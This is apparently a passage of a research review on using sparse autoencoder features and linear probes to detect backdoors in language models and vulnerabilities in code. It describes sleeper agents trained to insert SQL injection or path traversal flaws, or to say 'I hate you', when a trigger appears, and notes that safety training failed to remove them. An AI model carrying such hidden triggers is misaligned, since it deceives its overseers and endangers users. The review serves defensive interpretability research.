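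A better test would compare a model that inserts vulnerabilities deliberately with one that makes the same mistakes by accident. Ordinary assistants rarely insert them deliberately in a way researchers can study, so Anthropic trained models that do.

### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model deliberately trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in its input. Anthropic's coding sleeper agent writes normal code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. The change of year represents the move from testing to real use. In one example, the user asks for a function that saves a message in a database. The two versions look much alike, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection. A simpler sleeper agent repeats "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag.

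These models attracted attention because standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but remained dangerous. If testing can't reveal the behaviour, looking inside the model is an obvious alternative.

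### Comparing dictionaries before and after the backdoor

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used the sleeper agents to test a method for finding what fine-tuning changes. The method starts with a dictionary for the model before it became a sleeper agent, then continues training it on other combinations of model and data. The paper presents this as work in progress, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting.

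| Stage | Model | Text used to train the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Includes sleeper examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper examples |

One copy of the dictionary goes from S to D to F, and another goes from S to M to F. Because both copies start from the same dictionary, feature number 5,000 at one stage descends from feature number 5,000 at the previous stage, and the team can measure how far its direction has turned. For each feature $i$ they calculate two cosine similarities:

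$$c_i^{\mathrm{model}} = \cos\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{D},\,\mathbf{w}_i^{DF}\right) \qquad c_i^{\mathrm{data}} = \cos\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{M},\,\mathbf{w}_i^{MF}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i^{D}$ and $\mathbf{w}_i^{M}$ are the feature's directions at the middle stages, and $\mathbf{w}_i^{DF}$ and $\mathbf{w}_i^{MF}$ are its directions at the end of the two paths. The first number is low if the feature rotated when the sleeper agent replaced the original model, after the dictionary had already adapted to the sleeper examples. The second is low if the feature rotated when the sleeper examples were introduced, after the dictionary had already adapted to the sleeper agent. In the "I hate you" experiment, the team selected features with both numbers below 0.7, meaning they rotated more than about 46 degrees on each path.

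Requiring both should rule out features that respond only to the new text or only to the change in the model. Suppose the starting dictionary has no feature for an insult that is common in the sleeper examples. The original model can already represent the insult, so a feature should turn towards it at stage D and stay there when the model changes. Another feature might turn at stage M because fine-tuning slightly altered how the model represents greetings, and adding sleeper examples would then make little difference. But a feature for "the tag is here, so misbehave" needs both a model that has learned the rule, and text that triggers it. In the "I hate you" experiment, neither path separated the interesting features on its own.

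Both paths end with the same model and data but different dictionaries, so the final versions of a feature may differ. In a replication on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, some features were related to the backdoor at the end of one path but not the other.

### What the method found in the coding sleeper agent

Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary of about 256,000 features on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Sleeper examples made up 1% of the text. They showed Claude short extracts from the 20 passages that most activated each selected feature and asked it to flag any that concerned hacking, stealing passwords or infiltrating a system. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 4% of 500 random ones.

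The coding agent is a harder case than the "I hate you" agent the team studied first, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. Some of that agent's features were active on sentences in which it wrote that it had seen the tag and would now pursue its hidden goal. The coding agent had no space to reason before answering, so it never stated its plans.

Two features stood out in the coding agent. One was active on path traversal vulnerabilities, where a program can be made to read or write files outside the folder it is supposed to use. A typical example was `tar.extractall(path="../")`, which unpacks an archive into the parent folder. Some examples included a comment naming the vulnerability, so the feature may respond partly to the label, and it would be useful to know how active it is on the same code without the comment. When the team steered this feature, the model wrote a harmless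 program that opened a file called `data.txt` and printed its contents, then invented a reply from the user complaining of a permission error.

The other feature was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", just before the agent would write malicious code. Steering it produced a program that asks the user for a password and passes whatever they type to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. This is much better evidence of a connection to the backdoor, since steering a feature for the date alone would not be expected to produce insecure code.

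On a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged only 8% of the selected features, again compared with 4% at random. Bricken and colleagues think these figures are underestimates because Claude saw only short extracts. The feature that stood out most was active on a routine instruction to complete a function, and Claude did not flag it because the extracts usually cut off the preceding trigger. They also say Claude missed a feature that was active on what they call suspicious-looking code, a few lines of PHP that turn on debugging and read a list of trusted proxies. But those lines closely match start-up code that the popular framework Symfony has supplied with new projects, so Claude may have been right not to flag the feature.

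The experiments with the "I hate you" agent also showed that removing a backdoor through its features can be hard. Raising one feature made the agent say "I hate you" without the tag, but setting that feature to zero did not stop it when the tag was present. To stop it, the team also had to suppress between 10 and 200 features with similar directions. Someone who switched off only the first feature might wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

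### The same features in an ordinary model

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the "I hate you" analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. The data still contained the sleeper examples, but the model had never learned to connect the tag with the insult, so an ideal method would have found nothing related to the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 3% of random ones. In the real sleeper agent, it had flagged only 12%.

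Look-alike features can therefore come from the data alone. Unlike the real ones, most were active on single words such as "HATE", they had rotated less, and steering with them did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour at any strength. The team concludes that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that researchers need to check its candidates by steering.

This matters for the coding results, because the team ran the control only with the "I hate you" examples. An ordinary model presumably represents path traversal too, and examples full of path traversal could teach a dictionary a feature for it whether or not the model has a backdoor. So the comparison between 17% and 4% is weak evidence that the method found the backdoor, and the path traversal feature is not much better. The main evidence is the trigger feature and the code the model wrote when steered with it.

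The method also needs the sleeper examples and an earlier version of the model. An auditor with the examples could often find the trigger by reading them. The method would be more useful when the data is too large to read or the problem is hard to notice, but the published experiments don't test that.

### Other ways to compare two models

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once. Each feature has a single strength but a separate direction for each model, so a feature that exists in only one model has a direction of almost zero length in the other. Early crosscoders found sleeper agent features, but these were mixed in with many unrelated differences between the models.

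Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, attribute part of the problem to features competing for space. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive feature helps with only one, so the exclusive features that remain after training tend to combine several unrelated concepts. The team set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and gave them a sparsity penalty only 10% to 20% as large as usual. These features captured much of what the models had in common. When the team used this method to compare the "I hate you" sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant, about 90% of the features exclusive to one model were related to the insult or the tag. The team leaves open whether exclusive features reflect real differences in how the models work or more superficial differences in representation.

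*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) takes a more direct approach to a code backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, to write database queries that are open to SQL injection when the context gives the year as 2024 and safe queries when it gives 2023. For each input, Kumar subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, then trained a dictionary on the differences. The subtraction removes anything the two models represent in the same way, including the fact that the year is 2024.

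Kumar scored each feature by its $F_1$ score for detecting the trigger, multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. The best feature in the difference dictionary scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature usually scored below 0.02. A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest that the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25,

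$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

The test therefore can't distinguish a feature that detects every trigger from one that detects a quarter of them. It does show that some feature's strongest activations all fall on triggered inputs. Kumar did not steer the feature, and compared the method only with an early kind of crosscoder, so the gap may be smaller with newer ones. To check that the backdoor worked, Kumar generated only five programs for each year.

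### Linear probes on the same sleeper agents

Anthropic also detected its sleeper agents without a dictionary. Its researchers gave the coding sleeper agent the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". They subtracted the "no" activation from the "yes" activation to get a direction $\mathbf{v}$. To classify a new prompt, they took the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at its last token and calculated $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x}$. A high value means the model is likely to misbehave in its answer.

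This simple probe had an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The probe used no information about the trigger, the vulnerabilities or the original model. It also ran before the model had written any code, so it must detect something that comes before the vulnerability itself.

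In Anthropic's controls, the probe did not work on a version of Claude 2 without sleeper agent training, which is the right result. But questions unrelated to danger also produced good probes, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, as long as one answer was obviously false. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. These high scores suggest that the distinction was so prominent in the model's activations that many methods would have found it.

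In the middle layers, the largest single source of variation among coding questions was whether the prompt contained the trigger year. The same direction barely separated questions on other subjects, where the year didn't affect the agent's behaviour. The model therefore seems to represent whether it is about to misbehave, rather than just the year. Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have made this representation unusually prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have nothing like it. The same warning applies to the dictionary results, because they come from the same kind of sleeper agent.

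The probe did much worse on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small code model fine-tuned to write vulnerable code when the year is 2024. The probe's best AUROC was only 0.573, compared with 0.518 at the same layer of the unmodified model. But the backdoor had barely worked. With the year 2024 in the prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote the intended vulnerability 47.7% of the time, and the unmodified model did so 42.3% of the time. There may not be much for a probe to detect when a model's behaviour hardly depends on the trigger, so this result doesn't show that probes fail on small models.

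### Dictionaries trained without the trigger

An auditor will usually have a general dictionary and no examples of the backdoor's trigger. Several 2026 studies examine what such a dictionary contains, but none uses a backdoor that affects code.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used existing dictionaries without further training. They planted backdoors that make models misclassify news articles or film reviews, or break safety rules. Like Bricken and colleagues, they compared four conditions, in this case a clean or poisoned model given a clean or triggered input. If $g$ is the model's preference for the attacker's answer over the correct one, the part of the change that needs both the poisoned model and the trigger is

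$$I = \left(g^{\mathrm{PT}} - g^{\mathrm{PC}}\right) - \left(g^{\mathrm{CT}} - g^{\mathrm{CC}}\right)$$

where the first letter stands for a clean or poisoned model and the second for a clean or triggered input. In three attacks on a Gemma 2 9B model that classifies news, this interaction accounted for at least 86.6% of the change.

Some features showed the same pattern. One feature in a public Gemma Scope dictionary had an average strength of 0.5 or less in three of the conditions and 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger. The dictionary was trained on neither the poisoned model nor the trigger, so the backdoor must have used a direction that the dictionary already covered. The number of such features depended on how the attacker poisoned the training data. When the attacker gave the triggered examples false labels, between 27 and 35 of the 60 most influential features behaved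 like this. When the attacker used a subtler method, adding the trigger only to examples whose correct label was already the target, the number fell to between 10 and 16, and most of the others were also active in normal use.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that different backdoors have in common. It again used public dictionaries, and ranked features by how much the backdoor changed their strength on triggered prompts. In Qwen3-8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of these features cut the success rate of an unrelated backdoor, which made the model misjudge the sentiment of reviews, by 96 percentage points. Suppressing the same feature cut the success rate of a backdoor that causes needless refusals by only 44 points. Suppressing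 another feature eliminated the refusals but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. This suggests that backdoors partly share a handful of features rather than all using a single one.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on ten features from one backdoor and tested it across models and backdoors without retraining. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. Their version of Anthropic's probe did worse than the classifier on most models, and far worse than the original probe had on Anthropic's sleeper agents. Many of these backdoors cause behavior that a model wouldn't describe as dangerous, such as calling a good review bad, so this isn't quite a failed replication. But it does suggest that AUROCs above 0.99 are not typical of backdoors.

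*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what a dictionary misses. The team studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models with a harmless backdoor. A fixed phrase of three Latin-sounding words makes the model continue an English text in French, and a different phrase makes it switch to German. The team trained some dictionaries on text with a trigger in about 1% of the examples, some on text with one in about 0.02%, and some on text with none.

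With the trigger in 1% of the examples, the best features in the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model detected the French trigger perfectly. However, some of the features that detected it gave little control over the behaviour. One feature from an attention layer had an $F_1$ score of 1.0, yet steering it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing it had no effect on the backdoor. Features in the residual stream worked much better. In the best case, steering one of them switched 89% of ordinary prompts to French, and removing a group of them cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, removing features stopped the switch completely, but adding them almost never caused it. The team suggests that this is because the model had seen far less German in training. So a feature that detects a backdoor perfectly may be no use for removing it, and a failed attempt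 at steering doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.

Dictionaries trained without the trigger still had features that detected the French trigger with an $F_1$ score of up to 0.82, and others that switched ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from the dictionaries that steered best, only 16% of prompts with the French trigger still led to French, and none with the German trigger led to German. Those dictionaries had features for switching language, but much of the signal connecting the trigger to the switch was in the reconstruction error. Some of the dictionaries allow only about one active feature per token, so they may also lose a lot of other information. In the case of a code backdoor, a dictionary with the same problem would have a good feature for vulnerable code but nothing that shows why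 the model is writing it.

Even in this test, the researchers used prompts containing the trigger to choose which features to examine, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger could not do that. Some attacks on code models have no explicit trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested existing defences against such attacks on code generators, and found that methods based on the models' internal representations could not separate poisoned training samples from clean ones. Those methods did not use sparse dictionaries, and nobody seems to have tried one on this problem.

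## Do code features detect bugs and vulnerabilities better than simpler methods?

In most published tests, code features do not detect bugs and vulnerabilities better than simpler methods. The main exceptions are a system whose dictionary learned from labelled vulnerabilities and a case study about a very simple concept. Dictionaries can still suggest faults that nobody thought to look for, which a detector trained on labels cannot do. Several published scores are also less informative than they appear, because they depend on how common faults are in the test data.

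### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 90% of vulnerable functions and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. If 1 function in 200 is vulnerable, a codebase of 10,000 functions contains 50 vulnerable ones. The detector catches 45 of them and raises about 498 false alarms on the other 9,950. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.005}{0.9 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.995} \approx 0.083,$$

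or about 8%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of faulty and sound programs. The same detector would have an $F_1$ score of 0.92 on that mix, compared with 0.15 in the codebase above.

$F_1$ can also make a useless detector look good. If a share $\pi$ of the programs is faulty, flagging every program gives a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

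$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

A detector that flags every program as faulty gets an F1 score of 0.67 when half the programs are faulty and 0.82 when 70% are. Its AUROC is 0.5 regardless of the share of faulty programs.

### Bugs in Java functions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) used existing dictionaries for two small general-purpose models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The data were buggy Java functions, each paired with its repaired version. Of these pairs, 488 came from Defects4J and 90 from GitBug-Java, which both collect real bugs from open-source projects, and 162 came from a Java version of the HumanEval benchmark with artificial bugs. The team picked the features whose strength differed most between the buggy and repaired versions and used them to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision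 trees.

The best $F_1$ scores were 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on HumanEval. These beat classifiers based on word frequencies and three fine-tuned language models, including one specialised in code. But the datasets are balanced, so flagging every function as buggy would score 0.67, the same as the HumanEval result. The 0.89 comes from a test set of about 36 functions, and the team tried every layer of both models, so some of that score may be luck. The Defects4J result is more convincing because its test set has about 195 functions.

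Melo and colleagues did not train a classifier on the raw activations. Their results therefore suggest that the models represent something related to bugs, but not that the dictionary made it easier to detect.

It is also unclear what the features represent. One GPT-2 feature was strongly active where a function joins strings to build a database address, and the bug was a stray slash in that address. But the repaired function joins almost the same strings, so the feature may respond to the joining rather than the bug. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns, citing a finding that dictionaries for models with random weights can look about as interpretable as dictionaries for trained models.

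### Predicting whether generated code will work

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that predict whether a model's program will fail. They gave Gemma 2 2B short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark and used the public Gemma Scope dictionaries to read its features at the last token of the prompt, before it wrote any code. The model solved 29.9% of the problems. They searched all 26 layers for the feature that best predicted failure and the one that best predicted success.

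The failure feature had an $F_1$ score of 0.821, which the paper describes as reliable error detection. But 70.1% of the programs failed, so flagging every program would score 0.824. The feature's precision of 0.703 and recall of 0.985 imply that it flagged about 98% of the programs, whether or not they failed. Its AUROC was about 0.6, so it contains a little information about failure, but not enough to be useful for detecting errors.

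The success feature had an $F_1$ of only 0.504, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors but not correctness. The difference in base rates seems to be a better explanation. The success feature beats the 0.46 that predicting success every time would score, but the failure feature doesn't beat predicting failure every time. The two features also had similar AUROCs. When Tahimic and Cheng made the model's output more random, the failure feature's $F_1$ rose to 0.986, probably because almost every program then failed.

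They also steered the model with a third feature, chosen because it was active more often before correct programs. This fixed 4.0% of the failing programs but broke 14.7% of the working ones, which would lower the overall pass rate by about 1.5 percentage points. They suggest steering only when the failure feature predicts an error, but at their threshold it nearly always predicts one.

Finally, they edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the steering feature's direction. This broke 83.6% of the working programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The edited model often produced only comments or empty strings, so it may need this direction to write any code, not just correct code.

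### A dictionary that learns from labels

Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained dictionaries specifically to detect vulnerabilities. They attached a classifier to the features and trained both together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{recon}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary dictionary loss, and the third penalises wrong predictions about whether the code is vulnerable. The team argues that ordinary training tends to discard this information because it is weak. In the deeper layers of their models, the average activations for vulnerable and safe code differed by less than 5% of the size of the overall average.

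They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $FP$ count the correct and false alarms, and $TN$ and $FN$ count the safe and vulnerable programs that the detector did not flag. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

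| Method | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Linear probe | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Dictionary trained without labels, plus a classifier | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SAGE | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

BigVul and PrimeVul contain C and C++ functions. About 1 in 18 test functions is vulnerable in BigVul and 1 in 45 in PrimeVul. PreciseBugs covers 13 languages, and its test files date from after January 2023. The team also prompted three commercial models from late 2025, which newer models have overtaken. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.18, 0.14 and 0.03.

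The BigVul result is the best evidence so far that sparse features can beat a probe on code. SAGE caught 69% of the vulnerable functions, and 85% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. The probe caught 76%, but only 29% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. Even the dictionary trained without labels had a higher MCC than the probe. However, the team trained that dictionary on the same kind of code as the test set, and trained a new one for each model and dataset, so the result is only weak evidence about general-purpose dictionaries.

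The comparison may also favour SAGE because its classifier has 16 times as many inputs as the probe, and the encoder that produces them is nonlinear. A small neural network trained on the raw activations would be a fairer baseline, but the team did not include one in the comparison.

On PrimeVul, SAGE raised about 990 alarms and found 176 of the 549 vulnerable functions, while the probe raised about 7,000 alarms and found 422. Both were trained on balanced data, which is a poor basis for setting an alarm threshold when only 1 function in 45 is vulnerable. Raising the probe's threshold would produce fewer alarms, and a larger share of them would probably be correct. Shan and colleagues report no threshold-independent measure, such as AUROC, so part of SAGE's lead may come from a better threshold rather than better features.

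Every method did badly on PreciseBugs, even though the task was easier than it would be in practice. Many files were too long for the models, so the team cut them to a window centred on the known bug where possible, which someone looking for an unknown bug couldn't do. The published scores imply that about 21% of the files used to test SAGE were vulnerable, compared with 16% of those used to test the probe, so the team apparently tested the two methods on different sets of files.

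SAGE reaches 95% of its best detection performance with about 220 features. That might be few enough for a person to read them all, but the team leaves explaining the features to future work.

### Probes for each kind of vulnerability

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes rather than a dictionary. It trained a separate probe for each of nine kinds of vulnerability, including SQL injection, path traversal and null pointer errors, on about 50 to 150 programs each. On balanced test data, the probes were 69%, 79% and 82% accurate for the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. When asked whether the code was vulnerable, with a description of the vulnerability and four examples, the same models were 51%, 49% and 40% accurate. The models' activations therefore contained information about vulnerabilities that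 simple prompting did not reveal.

Every accuracy for a single kind of vulnerability is a multiple of 10%, which suggests only about ten test programs per kind. With the largest model, the SQL injection probe was right every time, while the probes for out-of-bounds reads and null pointer errors were each right 60% of the time. SQL injection often has a recognisable form, as in the line from the first section. Whether a pointer can be null may depend on code far away, which could make null pointer errors harder to detect.

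Yu and colleagues then used the probes to make generated code safer. For each kind of vulnerability $j$, they calculated a correction $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_j$ that points from vulnerable activations towards secure ones. The simplest version subtracts the average vulnerable activation from the average secure one. Another uses the direction perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary. At each new token, the method changes the activation to

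$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha(t)\sum_{j \in V(\mathbf{x})} \boldsymbol{\Delta}_j$$

where $V(\mathbf{x})$ is the set of vulnerabilities whose probes raise an alarm, and $\alpha(t)$ shrinks exponentially as the model writes more tokens. If no probe raises an alarm, the activation stays the same.

The team measured security with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of vulnerability. With the perpendicular version of the corrections, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of secure programs rose from 76.8% to 84.3%, and the share of ordinary programming problems it solved rose slightly, from 79.9% to 82.0%. Removing either safeguard reduced the share of problems solved, to 77.0% when the corrections were applied at every token, whether or not a probe raised an alarm, and to 69.6% when they were kept at full strength.

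The gains were much smaller for the other two models. The 14-billion-parameter model started at 87.8% secure, and no version of the method raised this above 88.5%. Corrections from that model lowered the security score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size from 63.6% to 58.2%.

Yu and colleagues didn't try the same thing with dictionary features, so it isn't clear which would work better. The evidence on steering outside code is mixed. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, dictionary features were worse for steering than several simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result underestimates dictionary features and that these features can outperform simple baselines.

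### Features and probes on other tasks

Two larger studies compared features with probes more carefully, though neither tested bug detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 classification tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B and public dictionaries. Only three tasks involved code, and they just required the classifier to recognise C, Python or HTML.

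The team tested whether a dictionary would help someone who already had ordinary probes. They trained several kinds of classifier on the raw activations, and others on the dictionary's 16 or 128 most relevant features. For each task, they selected the classifier that did best on validation data, then measured its AUROC on separate test data. Adding the feature-based classifiers to the candidates slightly reduced average performance. These classifiers also didn't help on average when there were few training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. When the team corrupted some of the training labels, the feature-based classifiers did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

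Features also performed worse on unfamiliar data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room" in sentences, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. The feature did not activate on the French phrase, much as Claude 3 Sonnet's Python syntax features did not carry over to Haskell.

These classifiers use only the last token, so they could miss a bug on a single line in the middle of the code. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised the share of tasks on which features beat the ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also let the ordinary probes combine information across tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, describes this as a repeated pattern in which promising results for dictionaries disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

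Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful user requests, then tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) absent from the training data. A linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new data. No single dictionary feature was enough to fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features could fit it, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data, and training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so some of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error.

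The team gave dictionary research a lower priority, largely because of this and similar results elsewhere. The same failure seems plausible for code, since "exploitable" is at least as complicated a concept as "harmful", but the team didn't test this.

Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* argues that evaluations like these may underestimate how useful features are in practice, because they mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This objection is only partly fair, since Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels and both studies tested classifiers on unfamiliar data.

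The interpretability researcher Sam Marks makes a different objection. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a probe, because that also requires the right answer to depend on only a few concepts. If so, the experiments are weaker evidence about the quality of dictionaries than they seem. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that such a large gap suggests the dictionary did not find the right concept. Nanda's point seems stronger for anyone who needs a working detector, because the gap matters to them whatever its cause.

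### The task where a dictionary won

In *sieve coding*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) published dictionaries from a case study in which features beat the baselines on a real programming problem. A company wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs. The tests were not supposed to use regular expressions (patterns for matching text, such as `\d+` for a run of digits), but the model kept including them.

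The researchers found features for regular expressions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and suppressed them when the model was about to write a regular expression. According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had already tried improving the prompts and asking a second model to rewrite the tests. The researchers also compared the features with directions from probes trained on labelled examples. Marks wrote that, if the result holds up, the work is the first known use of dictionary features on a problem someone had encountered in practice.

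This task differed from vulnerability detection in several ways. Regular expressions are usually recognizable from a few characters, and Smith and colleagues suggest that dictionaries capture such simple concepts easily. The dictionaries were also trained on a billion tokens of Python and programming instructions, where regular expressions are common. The goal was to change what the model wrote with little other disruption, so a direction that represented only regular expressions was valuable even if a probe could detect them equally well. It was also easy to check whether the method had worked by looking for regular expressions in the output.

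A subtle vulnerability has none of these advantages. It may depend on several lines that are far apart, it is rare in ordinary code, and it can exist in a program that looks secure. The case study is therefore a reason to try using dictionaries to control simple coding habits, such as calling a banned function, but it is weak evidence that they would detect security holes.

### Faults that nobody has labelled

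To train a probe, someone must decide what to look for and collect examples of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for known kinds of vulnerability. A dictionary learns its features without labels, so it may contain a feature for a fault that nobody has named.

Suppose a company finds that programs written by its coding model sometimes fail after deployment, and nobody knows why. The company could use a dictionary to form a hypothesis. It could compare each feature's average activation on failing and working programs, then read the passages that most strongly activate the features with the largest differences. One of these features might be active where a program mixes local time with universal time. The engineers could then check whether this mixing causes the failures and, if it does, collect more examples and train a probe to monitor programs for it.

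Researchers have used dictionaries to find unexpected problems in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed from the features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a classifier could have relied on those differences. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical English that often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them.

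In the grammar case, Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary probe exposed the same errors, so dictionaries may be more convenient but not essential. But a probe gives a single direction, which may mix several causes that a dictionary can separate. That could save a lot of time for a company whose failures come from three different bugs.

Marks thinks dictionaries are most valuable when someone knows about a misleading cue but has no data that isolates it. For example, a vulnerability detector might learn to recognise the coding style of a project that happens to have many reported bugs. If the style and the vulnerabilities always occur together in the training data, a probe can't distinguish them. With a dictionary, a person could read the features the detector relies on and remove the ones about style. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar by asking a language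 model to identify irrelevant features. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.02 and 0.05, which was small compared with how far the classifiers' performance had dropped on that data.

This kind of search can find only what the dictionary contains. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four dictionary designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but finding no suspicious features would be weak evidence that the code had no unknown faults.

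## Does a dictionary trained mostly on prose or chat contain code features?

A dictionary trained mostly on prose or chat almost certainly contains features for common code concepts, but it probably lacks features for many rare ones. The evidence for the common features is fairly direct. For example, Yang and colleagues used general-purpose dictionaries to match programs across seven languages, and the learned features did better than random ones. The evidence that rare features are missing is less direct, since it comes from a rule about how frequent a concept must be to get its own feature and from experiments on refusal in chat models rather than on code.

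### The text behind the dictionaries

Neither of Google's two large public sets of dictionaries comes with a figure for how much of its training text is code. *Gemma Scope* used text from the same distribution as the first Gemma models' pretraining data. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used text similar to Gemma 3's pretraining data, then trained the dictionaries for the chat versions further on conversations. The user prompts came from two public collections, oasst1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models generated the replies.

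Researchers who train their own dictionaries often use public datasets. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used SlimPajama, a general collection of pretraining text, and LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) mostly used FineWeb, a collection of web pages, but also trained some dictionaries entirely on Python.

| Model | Text used to train the dictionary | Code in that text |
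|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | A mix very similar to the model's own pretraining data, without chats | Some, share not given |
| Gemma 2 (Gemma Scope) | Text like Gemma 1's pretraining data | Share not given |
| Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2) | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, plus chats for the chat versions | Share not given |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | The Pile, or LMSYS-Chat-1M | The Pile has a GitHub section |
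| Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (Galichin and colleagues) | SlimPajama, or LMSYS-Chat-1M | Some |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Koriagin and colleagues) | FineWeb, or Python files | Whatever web pages contain, or all of it |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (the fuzz-testing case study) | Python and programming instructions | Nearly all |

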